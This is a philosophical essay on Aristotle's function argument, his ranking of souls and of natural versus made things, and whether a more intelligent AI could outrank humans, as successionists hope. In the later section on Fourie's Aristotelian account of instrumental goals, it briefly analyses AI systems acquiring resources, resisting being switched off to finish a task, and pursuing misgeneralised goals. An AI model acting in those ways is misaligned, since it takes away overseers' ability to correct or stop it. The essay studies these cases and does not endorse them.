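# Aristotle's function argument and the ranking of intellect up to divine contemplation

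## The question and Aristotle's vocabulary

Aristotle (384–322 BC) was a Greek philosopher who spent twenty years in Plato's Academy at Athens and later ran his own school there, the Lyceum. He held that human beings live well when they use reason well, and that reason sets them above plants and the other animals. The best use of reason, in his view, is contemplation, the exercise of understanding for its own sake. He also thought that god contemplates without interruption. These views raise a question Aristotle never had to face. If intellect is the best thing in us, and god is the best intellect, would a machine with a better intellect than ours matter more than we do?

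Some people now hope that AI will succeed humanity, a view called successionism. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) draw the opposite lesson from Aristotle and regard AI systems as "intelligent tools" for human flourishing. They recognize that the question troubles people because we have long located the special value of human beings in our intelligence, and a more intelligent machine would seem to put that value in doubt.

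### The works and how to refer to them

The views at issue are spread across several of Aristotle's works. He wrote two treatises on the good human life, the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Eudemian Ethics*, which cover much the same ground and have three books in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, most scholars take the Nicomachean version to be the later and better one, and it alone contains a series of arguments that the philosopher's life is superior to the politician's. Aristotle's theory of living things and their powers is in *On the Soul*, which many scholars cite by its Latin title, *De Anima*. His biological works, including *History of Animals*, *Parts of Animals* and *Generation of Animals*, deal with particular creatures. His account of god is in the *Metaphysics*, and his views on who should rule whom are in the *Politics*.

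Scholars cite Aristotle's works by the page, column and line of Bekker's 1831 Greek edition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Textual Transmission of the Aristotelian Corpus* gives the example "Cat. 2a3", which means the third line of the first column (a) on page 2, in the *Categories*. All modern scholarly editions and translations carry these numbers, so a reader can find the same line in any language. A Roman numeral followed by an Arabic numeral gives the book and chapter. The function argument, for example, is in *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, at 1097b22–1098a20.

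These treatises are dense texts connected with Aristotle's teaching. He did not write them for the public, and the dialogues he did publish survive only in quotations by other authors. Scholars often describe the treatises as lecture notes, and he or his companions probably revised them more than once. An argument that readers have debated for centuries may therefore take up only a dozen lines, with premises the reader has to supply.

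### The main terms

Aristotle builds most of his other paired terms on form and matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* explains the two with the example of a house. Its matter is the bricks and mortar, which could also have become a wall or an oven. Its form is the structure that makes them a shelter. Form in this sense is more than outward shape, since it explains why the matter is one kind of thing and not another.

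A capacity is a power that a thing has, and an activity (*energeia*) is the use of that power. Someone who knows geometry still knows it while asleep, and she uses that knowledge when she wakes and goes through a theorem. In *De Anima (On the Soul)*, Aristotle counts having knowledge as the first grade of actuality and using it as the second. He also uses *energeia* more narrowly, for activities that are complete at every moment, which include seeing but not building a house.

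The difference between having a virtue and using it matters a great deal in Aristotle's ethics. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that a man might have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would call him happy except for the sake of argument. He compares this to the Olympic games, where the crown goes to those who compete, and even the strongest man present wins nothing if he only watches.

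Aristotle uses these two pairs to define the soul (*psyche*) as the form of a living body, which we understand through the body's powers to feed itself, perceive, move and think. An oak has a soul in this sense, because it takes in nourishment and grows. He does not mean a ghost that lives in the body and might leave it. In *De Anima* II.1 he says we need not ask whether soul and body are one, just as we need not ask whether a piece of wax and its shape are one. He adds that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only, like the eye of a statue. A soul belongs to the first grade of actuality, since an animal still has one when it is asleep. He thinks the intellect may be separable from the body in a way that the other powers are not.

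The function (*ergon*) of a thing is its characteristic work, by which we judge whether it is a good one of its kind. A kitchen knife's function is to cut. The work may be an activity that leaves nothing behind, such as a harper's playing, or a product, such as a shoemaker's shoes. The English word "function" can mislead, so Lacewing, in *Aristotle's function argument*, recommends thinking of "functioning" rather than "purpose". The *ergon* of a thing is then its characteristic form of activity, and to ask for the human function is to ask what activity is characteristic of human beings, not what somebody made them for.

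Virtue (*arete*) is the excellence that enables a thing to perform its function well. The term covers more than moral qualities; sharpness, for example, is the virtue of a knife. In human beings, Aristotle distinguishes virtues of character, such as courage and justice, from virtues of intellect, such as practical and theoretical wisdom. Because virtue covers both, he can treat understanding the heavens and standing firm in battle as the same sort of achievement, since each is the excellent use of a human power.

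*Eudaimonia* is usually translated as "happiness", which is a poor translation if it suggests a mood. Aristotle means living and doing well over a complete life, the end for which we do everything else. He denies that a child can be happy, however cheerful, because a child cannot yet do the things that happiness consists of. When we call children happy, we are expressing a hope about them. One good day does not make a person happy either, just as one swallow does not make a spring. A happy life also needs some luck. Friends, money and health give a person the means to act well, and disasters as great as those of Priam, the king of Troy, can spoil a life that had gone well until old age.

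Aristotle's word for intellect is *nous*, the power to grasp what things are and the first principles from which knowledge starts. The word can also mean the grasp itself. Discursive reasoning (*dianoia*) moves step by step from premises to a conclusion. A pupil who works out the angles of a triangle line by line is reasoning discursively, but she could not begin without grasping what a triangle is, and that grasp is a case of *nous*. Aristotle does not always distinguish the words so sharply. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, he says that the best part of us may be called reason or something else.

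Contemplation (*theoria*) is the active exercise of understanding that a person already has, for no end beyond itself. An astronomer contemplates, for example, when she thinks through an explanation of eclipses that she has long understood, just to see how it holds together. A student still looking for that explanation is learning, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, learning cannot be the final end of a life because it aims at something further, the understanding in which it ends. In the highest form of *theoria*, the objects of thought are the basic causes that govern the universe. *Theoria* does not mean emptying the mind, as "meditation" might suggest. It also illustrates the distinction between having and using, since Aristotle's example of the second grade of actuality is a person who actively contemplates what he knows.

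### The argument under examination

We can use these terms to state the argument that would lead from Aristotle's praise of intellect to the conclusion that a machine might matter more than people.

1. A thing's good lies in performing its function well.
2. The human function is the activity of reason.
3. Living things rank by their powers, with reason on top.
4. Contemplation is reason's best activity, and beings better than humans have it more fully.
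5. A machine could have it more fully than humans.
6. Whatever has it more fully has the greater claim, even at the cost of human lives.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Aristotle never states it. The first four steps combine claims he makes in different books and for different purposes, and each needs a qualification. Steps 5 and 6 are later additions.

Aristotle reaches step 1 by way of the crafts. The goodness of a piper or a sculptor lies in the work they do, so he suggests that a human being's good "would seem to lie in his function, if he has one". He states this tentatively and calls the resulting account a rough outline whose details others can fill in. A good piper is one who pipes well, but whether piping well is good *for* the piper is a separate question.

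Aristotle argues for step 2 by elimination. Humans share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with horses and cattle, which leaves the life of reason. This covers the activity of the part of us that obeys reason as well as the part that reasons, so it includes generous acts as well as proofs. At this stage Aristotle has said nothing in favour of contemplation. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, reconstructs the Eudemian version as reaching its conclusion without appealing to a human function at all, and so avoiding a fallacy that critics allege against the Nicomachean version. If Lee is right, objections to the human function do not affect the Eudemian argument.

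The ranking in step 3 conflates an order of dependence with an order of value, which Aristotle treats in different places. In *On the Soul* he arranges the powers of living things in a series and compares it with the series of geometrical figures. The power to perceive potentially contains the power to feed, as the square potentially contains the triangle. Plants feed without perceiving, but every mortal creature that perceives also feeds. This order of dependence does not by itself make the later powers better than the earlier ones. The evidence for a ranking by value comes from passages such as *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7, where he calls reason the highest of our faculties.

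In *On the Soul*, Aristotle also writes that the power of thought belongs to "man and possibly another order like man or superior to him" (414b18–19). He allows that thinking beings superior to humans may exist, though he does not claim in this sentence that they do.

Aristotle fills that place in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.7–8, the source of step 4. He argues that the gods are the happiest beings and must be doing something, since nobody supposes that they sleep. It would be ridiculous to picture them returning deposits or facing danger bravely, so their activity must be contemplation, and human activity is happiest when it comes closest to theirs. But he adds that the life of moral virtue is also happy, in a secondary way, and that a human being who contemplates still needs food, health and other people. Scholars disagree about whether he thinks perfect happiness consists in contemplation alone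 or includes other goods.

"The more contemplation", Aristotle writes in X.8, "the more happiness is there in a life". This measures how well a life goes for whoever lives it, not what others owe to that life or should give up for it. Much of the appeal of the rest of the argument comes from the fact that the sentence also seems to describe a scale with no upper limit, on which a machine might one day rank above every human being.

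Nothing Aristotle wrote about made things supports Step 5, the claim that a machine could contemplate more fully than we do. He treats thinking as a power of soul, and he denies that an axe has a soul because only a natural body with a source of movement and rest in itself can have one. Anyone who defends this step must show that a machine could meet that condition or give a reason for dropping the condition.

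The last step departs furthest from Aristotle. It turns a comparison between activities into a claim on other beings' lives, and his gods make no such claim. He says that if they care for humans at all, they delight in human reason and reward those who cultivate it. Step 1 also fits poorly with this last step. If a thing's good lies in its own function, a machine that functioned superbly would attain a machine's good, and it is not clear why humans should sacrifice anything for that. Aristotle comes nearest to step 6 in the *Politics*, where he considers whether a person of outstanding virtue should rule over everyone else and defends the rule of masters over people he takes to be slaves by nature. Even there, the superior party's claim is only to rule. Ober and Tasioulas, who take their general framework from him, call the defence of slavery a doomed attempt and read it as a warning against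 treating beings with intellects comparable to ours as instruments.

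## The argument from the human function

Aristotle argues for steps 1 and 2 in about thirty lines of *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7. Just before this passage, he concludes that we want happiness for itself and that a life with it lacks nothing. He concedes that calling happiness the highest good is a platitude, since people agree on the word but disagree about what happiness is. The function argument is his attempt at a clearer account.

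### The text step by step

Aristotle writes that we might get that account "if we could first grasp the function of a human being" (1097b24–25). The Greek verb is in the optative, the mood for a mere possibility. Ciruzzi, in *El ergón como categoría política del ser humano*, infers that Aristotle has not yet committed himself to the claim that humans have a function.

Aristotle bases the argument on the principle that for a flautist, a sculptor or any craftsman, and for whatever else has a function, "the good and the 'well-done' is thought to reside in the function" (translation from *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*). The same would seem to hold for a human being, if a human being has a function (1097b25–28).

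Aristotle then introduces the premise that human beings have a function through two questions. Do the carpenter and the shoemaker have functions, while the human being has none and is idle by nature? And since the eye, the hand and the foot each have a function, does the human being not have one too, beyond those of the parts (1097b28–33)? The Greek for "idle" is *argos*, literally "without an *ergon*", a play on words lost in English.

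Aristotle next looks for a function peculiar (*idion*) to human beings. He rules out nutrition, growth and perception because other living things share them, which leaves an active life of what has reason (1097b33–1098a4). "Active" translates *praktike*, which several translators render as "practical" or "of action". Pires de Oliveira (2020), in *The introduction of the moral psychology in the ergon argument*, objects that "practical" would confine the human function to moral conduct and bring I.7 into conflict with Book X, where Aristotle counts the contemplative life as happy. He cites *Politics* 1325b14–21, where Aristotle calls thinking for its own sake more active than thinking for the sake of results. On this reading, *praktike* introduces the point Aristotle makes in the next lines of I.7, that he means the use of reason and not merely its possession (1098a5–7).

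Aristotle uses the example of a lyre-player to connect function with virtue. A lyre-player and an excellent lyre-player have the same function, playing the lyre, but the excellent one does it well. If the human function is activity of soul in accordance with reason, "or not without it", then a good human being performs this activity well, and to do anything well is to do it in accordance with the virtue that belongs to it (1098a7–15). The human good therefore "turns out to be activity of soul in accordance with virtue" and, if there are several virtues, in accordance with "the best and most complete", a phrase that some readers take as an early hint of contemplation. The human good also requires a complete life (1098a16–20).

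We can set the argument out as follows.

1. If a thing has a function, its good and its doing well lie in that function.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. The function of a thing is peculiar to it.
4. Plants share nutrition and growth with us, and animals share perception. Only the active life of reason is left.
5. So the human function is activity of soul in accordance with reason, or not without it. (From 2, 3 and 4.)
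6. A good member of a kind has the same function as any other member, and performs it well.
7. To perform a function well is to perform it in accordance with the virtue proper to it.
8. So the human good is activity of soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. (From 1, 5, 6 and 7, with the rider that one day does not make anyone happy.)

### Plato's version and the Eudemian version

Before Aristotle, Plato had Socrates use this pattern of argument in the *Republic* to show that just people are happier than unjust ones (352d–354a). Socrates defines a thing's function as what it alone can do, or what it does better than anything else. His examples include horses, eyes, ears and pruning-hooks. A dagger or a chisel can cut a vine shoot, but a pruning-hook does it best, so cutting vines is the hook's function. Whatever has a function also has a virtue, through which it performs the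 function well. The soul's functions are to manage, rule, deliberate and live, and its virtue is justice. So the just soul lives well, and whoever lives well is happy.

Aristotle keeps the sequence of function, virtue and doing well, but in I.7 he leaves open which virtues the human function calls for. He also seems to have found fault with Plato's definition of *ergon*. Baker (2015), in *The Concept of Ergon*, uses the art of housebuilding to explain the difficulty. This art is better than any other both at producing houses and at the activity of building them. Plato's test therefore picks out both, although he treats only the house as the art's *ergon*. In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle compares the various things that one art can achieve, instead of comparing the art with other arts. He takes the last of these things as the *ergon*, which for housebuilding is the house, since the builder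 does the rest for its sake. An eye achieves nothing further by seeing, as far as its own work goes, so its *ergon* is the activity of seeing.

The function argument of *Eudemian Ethics* II.1 reaches nearly the same definition of happiness in a different way. Lee takes it to be a series of six divisions. Aristotle starts with all the goods that a human being can achieve in action, splits them in two, keeps the better class, and splits again. Goods in the soul are better than goods outside it. Within the soul, what a state or capacity is for is better than the state or capacity itself. The function of the soul's virtue is better than the function of any lesser state. That function must be either an activity or the product of a process, and Aristotle uses sleep to decide between them. A sleeping builder may still have achieved his function, because the house stands, but a sleeping thinker is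 not thinking. The soul's function is like the thinker's, so it is an activity. The last two divisions add that the virtue and the life must both be complete.

The function in this argument belongs to the soul, and it is to live, which plants and animals do as well. Aristotle does not need anything peculiar to human beings here, and he does not rule anything out on the ground that other creatures share it. The drawback of this approach appears in the first division, where he prefers goods in the soul because everyone takes the end of life to be wisdom, virtue or pleasure, or some combination of these, and all three are in the soul. Someone who thinks that her children's happiness is part of her own will not grant him that. Lee accepts the consequence that, on the Eudemian argument, the happiness of friends and family and the outward success of our actions cannot be parts of our happiness,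 even though we may need some external goods to attain it.

### Whether human beings have a function

The *Nicomachean Ethics* relies much more on the human function, and the evidence for it looks thin. In an article that Ciruzzi reports, Rachel Barney asks why humans should have a function just because five other things, not very similar to them, have one: the carpenter, the shoemaker, the eye, the hand and the foot. Terence Irwin and Sarah Broadie conclude that Aristotle only wants to illustrate what a function is, not to prove that humans have one.

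Ciruzzi replies that a weak induction is still an induction, and locates the weakness in the move from accidental properties to essential ones. A man can remain a man whether or not he is a carpenter, but if there is a human function, it belongs to him because he is human. Ciruzzi repairs the argument by adding an assumption from the *Politics*, that human beings are by nature political animals and that everyone who belongs to a political community has some work to do in it. Jirsa, in *To ergon tou anthropou*, likewise notices that organs and crafts have their functions within something larger, the living body and the city. He thinks it would be very odd if human beings, whose parts and social roles have functions, had no function of their own, though he does not claim that the examples prove they have one.

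It would be odd for a whole to have no function when its parts have one, but it is possible. Every member of a crowd may have a job even though the crowd has none. The appeal to the city also raises a problem. An eye's work is good for the animal it belongs to. If a human being had a function in the same way, as part of a city, the work might be good for the city and leave open what is good for the person who does it, which is what Aristotle set out to discover.

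We can avoid this trouble with a weaker definition of "function". Barney defines a thing's function as the activity proper to it or characteristic of it, so premise 2 claims only that there is something human beings characteristically do. Korsgaard is more exact in *Aristotle's function argument* (2008). Drawing on the account of form and matter in the *Metaphysics*, she holds that a function is how a thing does what it does, not a purpose it serves. *Good, Reason and Objectivity in Aristotle* defends the argument on similar grounds against the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that Aristotle's account of the human good depends on a "metaphysical biology". Aristotle does explain much of nature by ends, but he can speak of functions without relying on all of those explanations.

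Baker thinks that "characteristic activity" is still the wrong translation, even though the human *ergon* does turn out to be an activity. Aristotle is looking for the best thing a human being can achieve. If the sculptor's *ergon* were sculpting, premise 1 would mean that the sculptor's good is to sculpt well. That wouldn't help us find the best thing a sculptor can achieve, which is presumably a sculpture. Baker therefore understands a thing's *ergon* in terms of the best it can achieve as the kind of thing it is. He cites a fragment of the early *Protrepticus* in which Aristotle says that when a thing can achieve several things, the best of them is always its *ergon*. A doctor purges and massages, for example, but the doctor's *ergon* is health. This reading makes premise 1 relevant to the search for happiness, but it also makes premise 2 more demanding than it is for Barney or Korsgaard,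 because we must suppose that one of the things human beings achieve stands to the others as health stands to purging.

Korsgaard's reading is the easiest of these for a modern reader to accept, because few people would deny that there is a characteristically human way of doing things or that reasoning plays a large part in it.

### Why what is peculiar to us should be good

Aristotle looks for the function among the things that only we do, and it is not obvious why he should. Bernard Williams made the point in *Morality* (1972), in a passage that Jirsa quotes. If we simply look for what distinguishes human beings from other animals, Williams argued, we might as well end up with a morality that tells people to spend as much time as possible making fire, or to have sex without regard to season, or to despoil the environment, or to kill things for fun. Cruelty may be as much our own as geometry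 is. (The gods raise the opposite problem, since they contemplate too.)

Jirsa replies that Aristotle's ethics starts from credible opinions, and since nobody seriously holds that the good life consists in lighting fires, Aristotle need not discuss the idea. This is a fair description of Aristotle's method, but it concedes most of Williams's point. If we rule out killing for fun because we already know that it is no way to live, then we are selecting the function by our moral opinions rather than by what is peculiar to humans.

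A better reply is that "peculiar" means more than "found nowhere else". Achtenberg (1991), in *The Role of the Ergon Argument in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, takes the function to be a thing's proper function, the one that defines it. Jennifer Whiting's 1988 defence of the argument also ties the human function to the human essence, so a trait can be unique to humans without being part of that essence. Fire-making is such a trait, since a people that had never discovered fire would still be human.

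Korsgaard's reading explains why reason has a better claim to be the human function than fire-making or killing for fun. Human beings act by making rational choices, and an action of this kind expresses "the agent's conception of what is worth doing for the sake of what". People make fires and kill for fun by choosing to, so these activities are exercises of reason rather than alternatives to it. A cat also kills, but without first judging that killing is worthwhile. Achtenberg explains what this means for Williams's objection. Since we cannot help living by reason in this sense, Aristotle is urging us to do it well, not to spend more time on whatever distinguishes us from the animals.

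Cruelty is harder to rule out, however. A man may torment people with foresight and patience, and nothing in I.7 shows that he reasons badly. The words "in accordance with virtue" exclude him only if justice and kindness are virtues of rational activity, in the way that a good ear is a virtue in a musician. In a companion essay, *Aristotle on function and virtue* (2008), Korsgaard asks how the moral virtues could contribute to rational activity and distinguishes five answers that the *Nicomachean Ethics* suggests. Achtenberg cites a relevant remark from Book VI, that virtue makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes the means to it right (1144a6–9). The tormentor is good only at finding means, so to condemn him on Aristotle's terms we have to accept that reason can also get aims right or wrong. Aristotle has not argued for that by the end of I.7.

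Wilkes (1980), in *The Good Man and the Good for Man in Aristotle's Ethics*, objects instead that the elimination removes too much. In *On the Soul* the human form includes the powers to digest, move and perceive as well as the power to reason, and a function that matched this form would have to be equally complex. The phrase "or not without it" partly answers her objection. Reason guides us in eating at the right time and in the right amount, and temperance is the virtue of doing this well. Digestion remains outside the function because it does not respond to reason.

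### From a good human being to what is good for one

Even if the good human being is the one who reasons and acts virtuously, it still seems possible to ask whether this is good for her. P. Glassen raised this difficulty in a 1957 article. *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005) summarizes it as the objection that the argument seems to answer "What is a good human being?" when it was meant to answer "What is good for a human being?" Sharpness makes a knife good without benefiting the knife, and a just man may suffer because he is just. David Bostock seems to consider this the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while other scholars are not troubled by it.

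A small change of wording makes the step easy to miss. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, begins its list of premises with the claim that the good for a thing depends on its distinctive function. Aristotle writes only that the good of a flautist or a sculptor seems to reside in the function, and he does not add that it is good for them. The good that resides in flute-playing could be the excellence of the playing or some benefit to the flautist, and craftsmen are bad examples for telling the two apart, since a fine flautist may be poor and miserable. Plato's version is ambiguous in the same way, because "living well" can mean living admirably or having a life that goes well.

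Wilkes tries to close the gap by appealing to what the human function is. She describes the best man as using his reason to the full "to gain for himself the best life possible". Reason is the power by which we work out how to live, so someone who excels in its use will also do best for himself, which is not true of someone who excels at the flute. This connects being good at reasoning with getting what is good. But it leaves open what that good is, and a clever egoist could accept all of it and conclude that he should be just only when justice benefits him.

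Jirsa appeals to pleasure. Aristotle thinks that each kind of creature takes most pleasure in its own activity, and hardly anyone will deny that pleasure is at least one good for the person who feels it. If someone denies that the virtuous life is pleasant, Jirsa thinks Aristotle can only tell him to try it. This reply is less evasive than it sounds, because Aristotle says near the start of the *Ethics* that people without experience of life get little from lectures on ethics, and he never promised to convert the immoralist. But it means that the function argument cannot persuade anyone who does not already find virtue attractive.

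The knife may be a misleading example, because damp is bad for a knife only in the sense that it makes the knife less useful to us. An oak that roots deeply and bears acorns is a good oak, and it is also doing well itself. Achtenberg explains virtue in these terms, as what completes a partly developed member of a kind, much as tiles complete a house. Lee finds the same thought in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where each thing strives for its own good, the eye for sight and the body for health. There "good" means good for a member of the kind from the start of the argument, and the best life for any representative human being is that person's own happiness. On this reading, the Eudemian argument needs no further step from being a good human being to what is good for one.

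The Nicomachean argument can borrow this solution only with the further premise that whatever completes a living thing as a member of its kind is also good for it. This is hard to doubt for health and eyesight, but harder to believe of the courage that gets a soldier killed at twenty. Readers who feel Glassen's objection strongly usually have such a case in mind. Aristotle could answer that the soldier does better to act finely for a short time than to save himself by running away. That may be true, but it is a claim about how a human life goes best, which the thirty-line argument in I.7 assumes.

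### What the standard measures

Given that premise, the argument provides a standard for judging a human being as a human being, and a reason for each of us to try to meet it. The standard comes from the human function and applies only to human beings.

A knife is good because it cuts cleanly, and a horse, according to *Nicomachean Ethics* II.6, is good because it runs well, carries its rider and stands its ground before the enemy. We cannot use premise 1 to say which of the two is better without specifying a kind or purpose. The knife is better for slicing bread, but that purpose is ours, and failing at it does not make the horse a worse horse. The horse can do many more things than the knife, including feed itself and see, but this does not make it a better horse than the knife is a knife. Nor can we infer from I.7 that a lame horse, which is a bad horse, is a worse thing than a sharp knife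 or a better one.

The same holds for a human being as for the knife. Aristotle set perception aside when looking for our function because horses and oxen share it. He did not say there that it was a lowly power, and a horse without reason lacks nothing that its own function requires. The function argument justifies comparing one lyre-player with another, or a person who lives by reason well with one who does so badly. But to rank human beings above horses, or some other being above humans, Aristotle needs premises about the powers themselves, which he does not state in I.7.

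## Plants, animals, humans and made things: the kinds of soul

Aristotle describes these powers in *De Anima* II.1–4. His general definition of soul requires a body with organs, which even plants have, since their leaves shelter their fruit and their roots take in food as a mouth does. But he treats this definition as a sketch. Plants, animals and human beings live in different ways, and he thinks it would be absurd to define soul in general without asking what each kind of soul is.

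### The powers of soul

For Aristotle, a thing is alive if it thinks, perceives, moves itself about, or feeds and grows. Plants only feed, grow and reproduce, all through the nutritive power. He includes reproduction because a perishable thing cannot last for ever and can share in the eternal only by producing another like itself.

Plato had already given plants a soul, along with sensations and desires. Sorabji (1974) explains in *Body and Soul in Aristotle* that Aristotle agreed plants have souls but denied that they have sensations, so he had to extend the concept of soul to processes that involve no awareness. He thought these processes needed a soul to explain them because a plant develops and preserves a distinctive organization rather than expanding haphazardly.

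Perception makes a living thing an animal. All animals have at least the sense of touch, and many have no sight, hearing or smell. Aristotle infers that every animal also has desires, since anything that can touch can feel pleasure and pain, and anything that can feel pleasure and pain wants what is pleasant. He applies the same reasoning to insects that have survived being cut in two. Each half still perceives and moves, so it must have desires too.

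Few living things have the rational power, which Aristotle calls calculation and thought. Mortal beings that can calculate also have all the other powers. He limits this claim to mortal beings because intellect seems to him "a widely different kind of soul", able to exist apart from the rest. This leaves room for the thinkers superior to man whom he mentions at 414b16–19, since they might think without needing to eat. A perishable thing that calculated but took no food would break his rule, but he does not consider this case.

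Aristotle uses a comparison with geometrical figures (414b28–32) to explain how one power can contain another. A diagonal divides a square into two triangles, but until someone draws it there is only a square. Similarly, a horse has a single soul with feeding as one of its powers, not a plant's soul with an animal's soul on top. Sorabji likewise says the capacities form a unity, "not a mere conglomeration". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nutritive power comes first because every living creature grows, matures and declines, and none could do so without it.

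### Dependence, explanation and value

In the *Categories*, Aristotle distinguishes several senses in which one thing can be "prior" to another. We can use these senses to separate this order of dependence from an order of value.

One kind of priority is one-way dependence. In Aristotle's example, one is prior to two because if there are two things there must be one, but there can be one without two. In the *Metaphysics*, he calls this priority "in respect of nature and substance" and says that Plato used it too. By this test the nutritive power is prior to perception and, in mortal beings, to thought. Priority in this sense does not make a power better, since nutrition would then rank above thought.

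In another sense, a cause is prior to its effect even where neither can exist without the other, as Aristotle says in *Categories*. In an animal, the perceptive power explains much about the body. In *On the Generation of Animals* II.5, Aristotle argues that without a perceptive soul there could be no face, hand or flesh, except in the sense in which a corpse has them. He also thinks that an embryo first lives like a plant, then acquires perception, and last develops the character peculiar to its species, which is the goal of the process. But the need to feed, which animals share with plants, also helps to explain touch, which plants lack, since he calls touch the sense for food.

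Showing that Aristotle treats one power as prior to another does not show that he thinks it better. In the *Categories*, he mentions that people also call what is "better and more honourable" prior, but he finds this use of the word perhaps the most far-fetched of all. The clearest direct evidence that he ranks the powers by value is in his work on reproduction. In Book II he explains why there are animals at all by appealing to what is better. Soul is better than body, he writes, and a living thing is better than a lifeless one because it has a soul. Two chapters later he adds that souls differ "in honour and dishonour". At the end of Book I he compares the powers themselves, saying that perception is a kind of knowledge, worth a great deal compared with the condition of lifeless things but little compared with the use of intellect.

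The *De Anima* passage on superior thinkers belongs with these passages, since the Greek word translated as "superior" is *timioteron*, "more honourable". Aristotle uses it while discussing dependence, which may be one reason why readers confuse the order of honour with the order of dependence.

Aristotle ranks the kinds of soul by value, and he also ranks the animal species. But he asserts the ranking while explaining something else and hardly argues for it. He also measures value in two ways, by life and by knowledge. The two measures never conflicted because everything he believed to have knowledge was also alive. They would conflict over a machine that had knowledge without being alive, which would rank below grass if measured by life but might rank above a horse if measured by knowledge.

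### Natural things and made things

Only a natural body can have a soul, and Aristotle explains in *Physics* II.1 what makes a thing natural. Animals, plants and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) each have within themselves a source of change and rest. They move, grow or alter because of what they are. A bed, considered as a bed, has no such source. It falls when dropped and rots in the rain because it is made of wood. A thing can have a nature without having a soul, as Sorabji's discussion of the elements makes clear, since earth and fire are lifeless but move by nature.

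Antiphon, an earlier thinker, argued that the real nature of a thing is its material. If someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, he said, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Aristotle replies that human beings do come from human beings. A carpenter has to shape each new bed, but living things pass on their form, so their form is their nature more than their material is.

For Aristotle, self-movement is not enough to give a thing a nature, because some made things can also change themselves. He compares them to a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is in the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor. Made things may likewise contain the source of some change in themselves, "but not in virtue of what they are".

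This account of nature affects what can be good for a made thing. Aristotle distinguishes two meanings of "for the sake of": the end an action achieves and the being it is meant to benefit. A ship's helm is for steering, and it benefits the people on board. The helmsman knows what form it should have and the carpenter knows which wood to use, but neither has to ask what would benefit the helm. An oak's roots, by contrast, are for feeding, and they benefit the oak itself.

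1. A thing has a good of its own only if it has an end whose achievement benefits that thing.
2. It has such an end only if the end comes from its own nature.
3. A made thing, as such, has no nature.
4. So a made thing, as such, has no good of its own.

Aristotle states only premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 are reconstructions, and premise 2 is the more doubtful. If the conclusion is true, a helm can still be a good helm, but nothing can be good for it, and its end belongs to the people who make and use it.

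### Systems that learn and pursue goals

A bed may be a poor model for AI systems, which, unlike beds, change through training and sometimes pursue goals that no designer chose. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that AI systems are still artefacts, though complex ones, with ends that people impose through design, training and use. He focuses on instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which are useful for achieving many other goals.

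Fourie explains these goals by what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, although nothing in a brick tends towards being a house. Similarly, if training rewards planning far ahead and the system then operates where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to do its task, even if nobody told it to. Fourie attributes other unplanned behaviour to accident, as when a man goes to market on other business and happens to meet someone who owes him money. He expects both sorts of behaviour because the system involves several layers of hardware, software, companies and users, whose ends may conflict.

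On this account, a system with no interest in surviving might still resist being switched off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. For an oak, by contrast, staying alive is part of doing well.

This shows that we can explain such behaviour without assuming the system has its own nature, but not that it lacks one. Fourie classifies AI systems as artefacts before discussing their goals, and he acknowledges that hypothetical necessity also applies to living things, so we cannot use it to tell whether an end is imposed or natural.

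Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded, is a harder case for him. Nobody meant to impose that goal, and it does not seem to be an accident in Aristotle's sense either. Aristotle denies in *Physics* II.5 that chance causes what happens always or for the most part, and the system may pursue its goal very regularly. Fourie could reply that a warped ruler also gives the wrong length every time, and nobody thinks it has ends of its own. I find no fault in the comparison as far as it goes, but it means having an end of one's own takes more than steadily pursuing an end nobody else chose.

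The New Atlantis' *AI Will Seem to Be Alive* suggests that being alive may also require the capacity to thrive or fail to thrive. We can ask whether a ficus is healthy, but not whether a lump of clay is wilting. The essay agrees that chairs and self-driving cars have only the functions people give them. It then takes up the technologist Brendan McCord's question of whether an artefact could begin to show "its own inner principle of change". The essay imagines a decades-long mission to the asteroid belt in which robot queens produce workers and further queens. The new colonies adapt to their surroundings and in time evolve beyond anything their programmers expected. The introduction to the series, *Will AI Be Alive?*, describes the embodied AI of the near future as already "in a partial but real sense, an artificial form of life".

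The essay also counts an AI's capacity to surprise us as a reason to call it alive. This is weak evidence, because Fourie can explain surprising behaviour without appealing to life. The colony's capacity to thrive is better evidence. If the robots multiplied and repaired themselves but never sent any minerals home, they would fail their owners, but it would still make sense to say that the colony was doing well. It would not make sense to say this of a bed that nobody can sleep in.

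### Whether origin settles the matter

People made the first robots, but the colony's ends may no longer belong to them, because an origin in craft need not determine what a thing later is. Aristotle's biology supports this view. He thinks the father shapes the embryo from outside, and he compares the embryo with a work of art, which does not contain its maker. Yet once the young animal has separated from its parents, Aristotle writes, it must manage itself "like a son who has set up house away from his father". It can do this because it has its own source of growth, which he locates in the heart. When he contrasts real animals with animals of stone or wood, he says that the stone and wooden ones lack this source of growth and does not mention their ancestry.

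Aristotle also believes that some living things arise spontaneously, without parents, so a thing need not come from its own kind to have a nature. If a chemist assembled an acorn molecule by molecule and it grew into a tree, drought would be bad for the tree regardless of how the chemist planned to use the timber.

Aristotle writes in *Physics* II.1 that no artificial product has in itself the source of its own production, which seems to count against the reply. But an individual animal does not produce itself either. Its parents do, and robots that built other robots would resemble animals in this respect.

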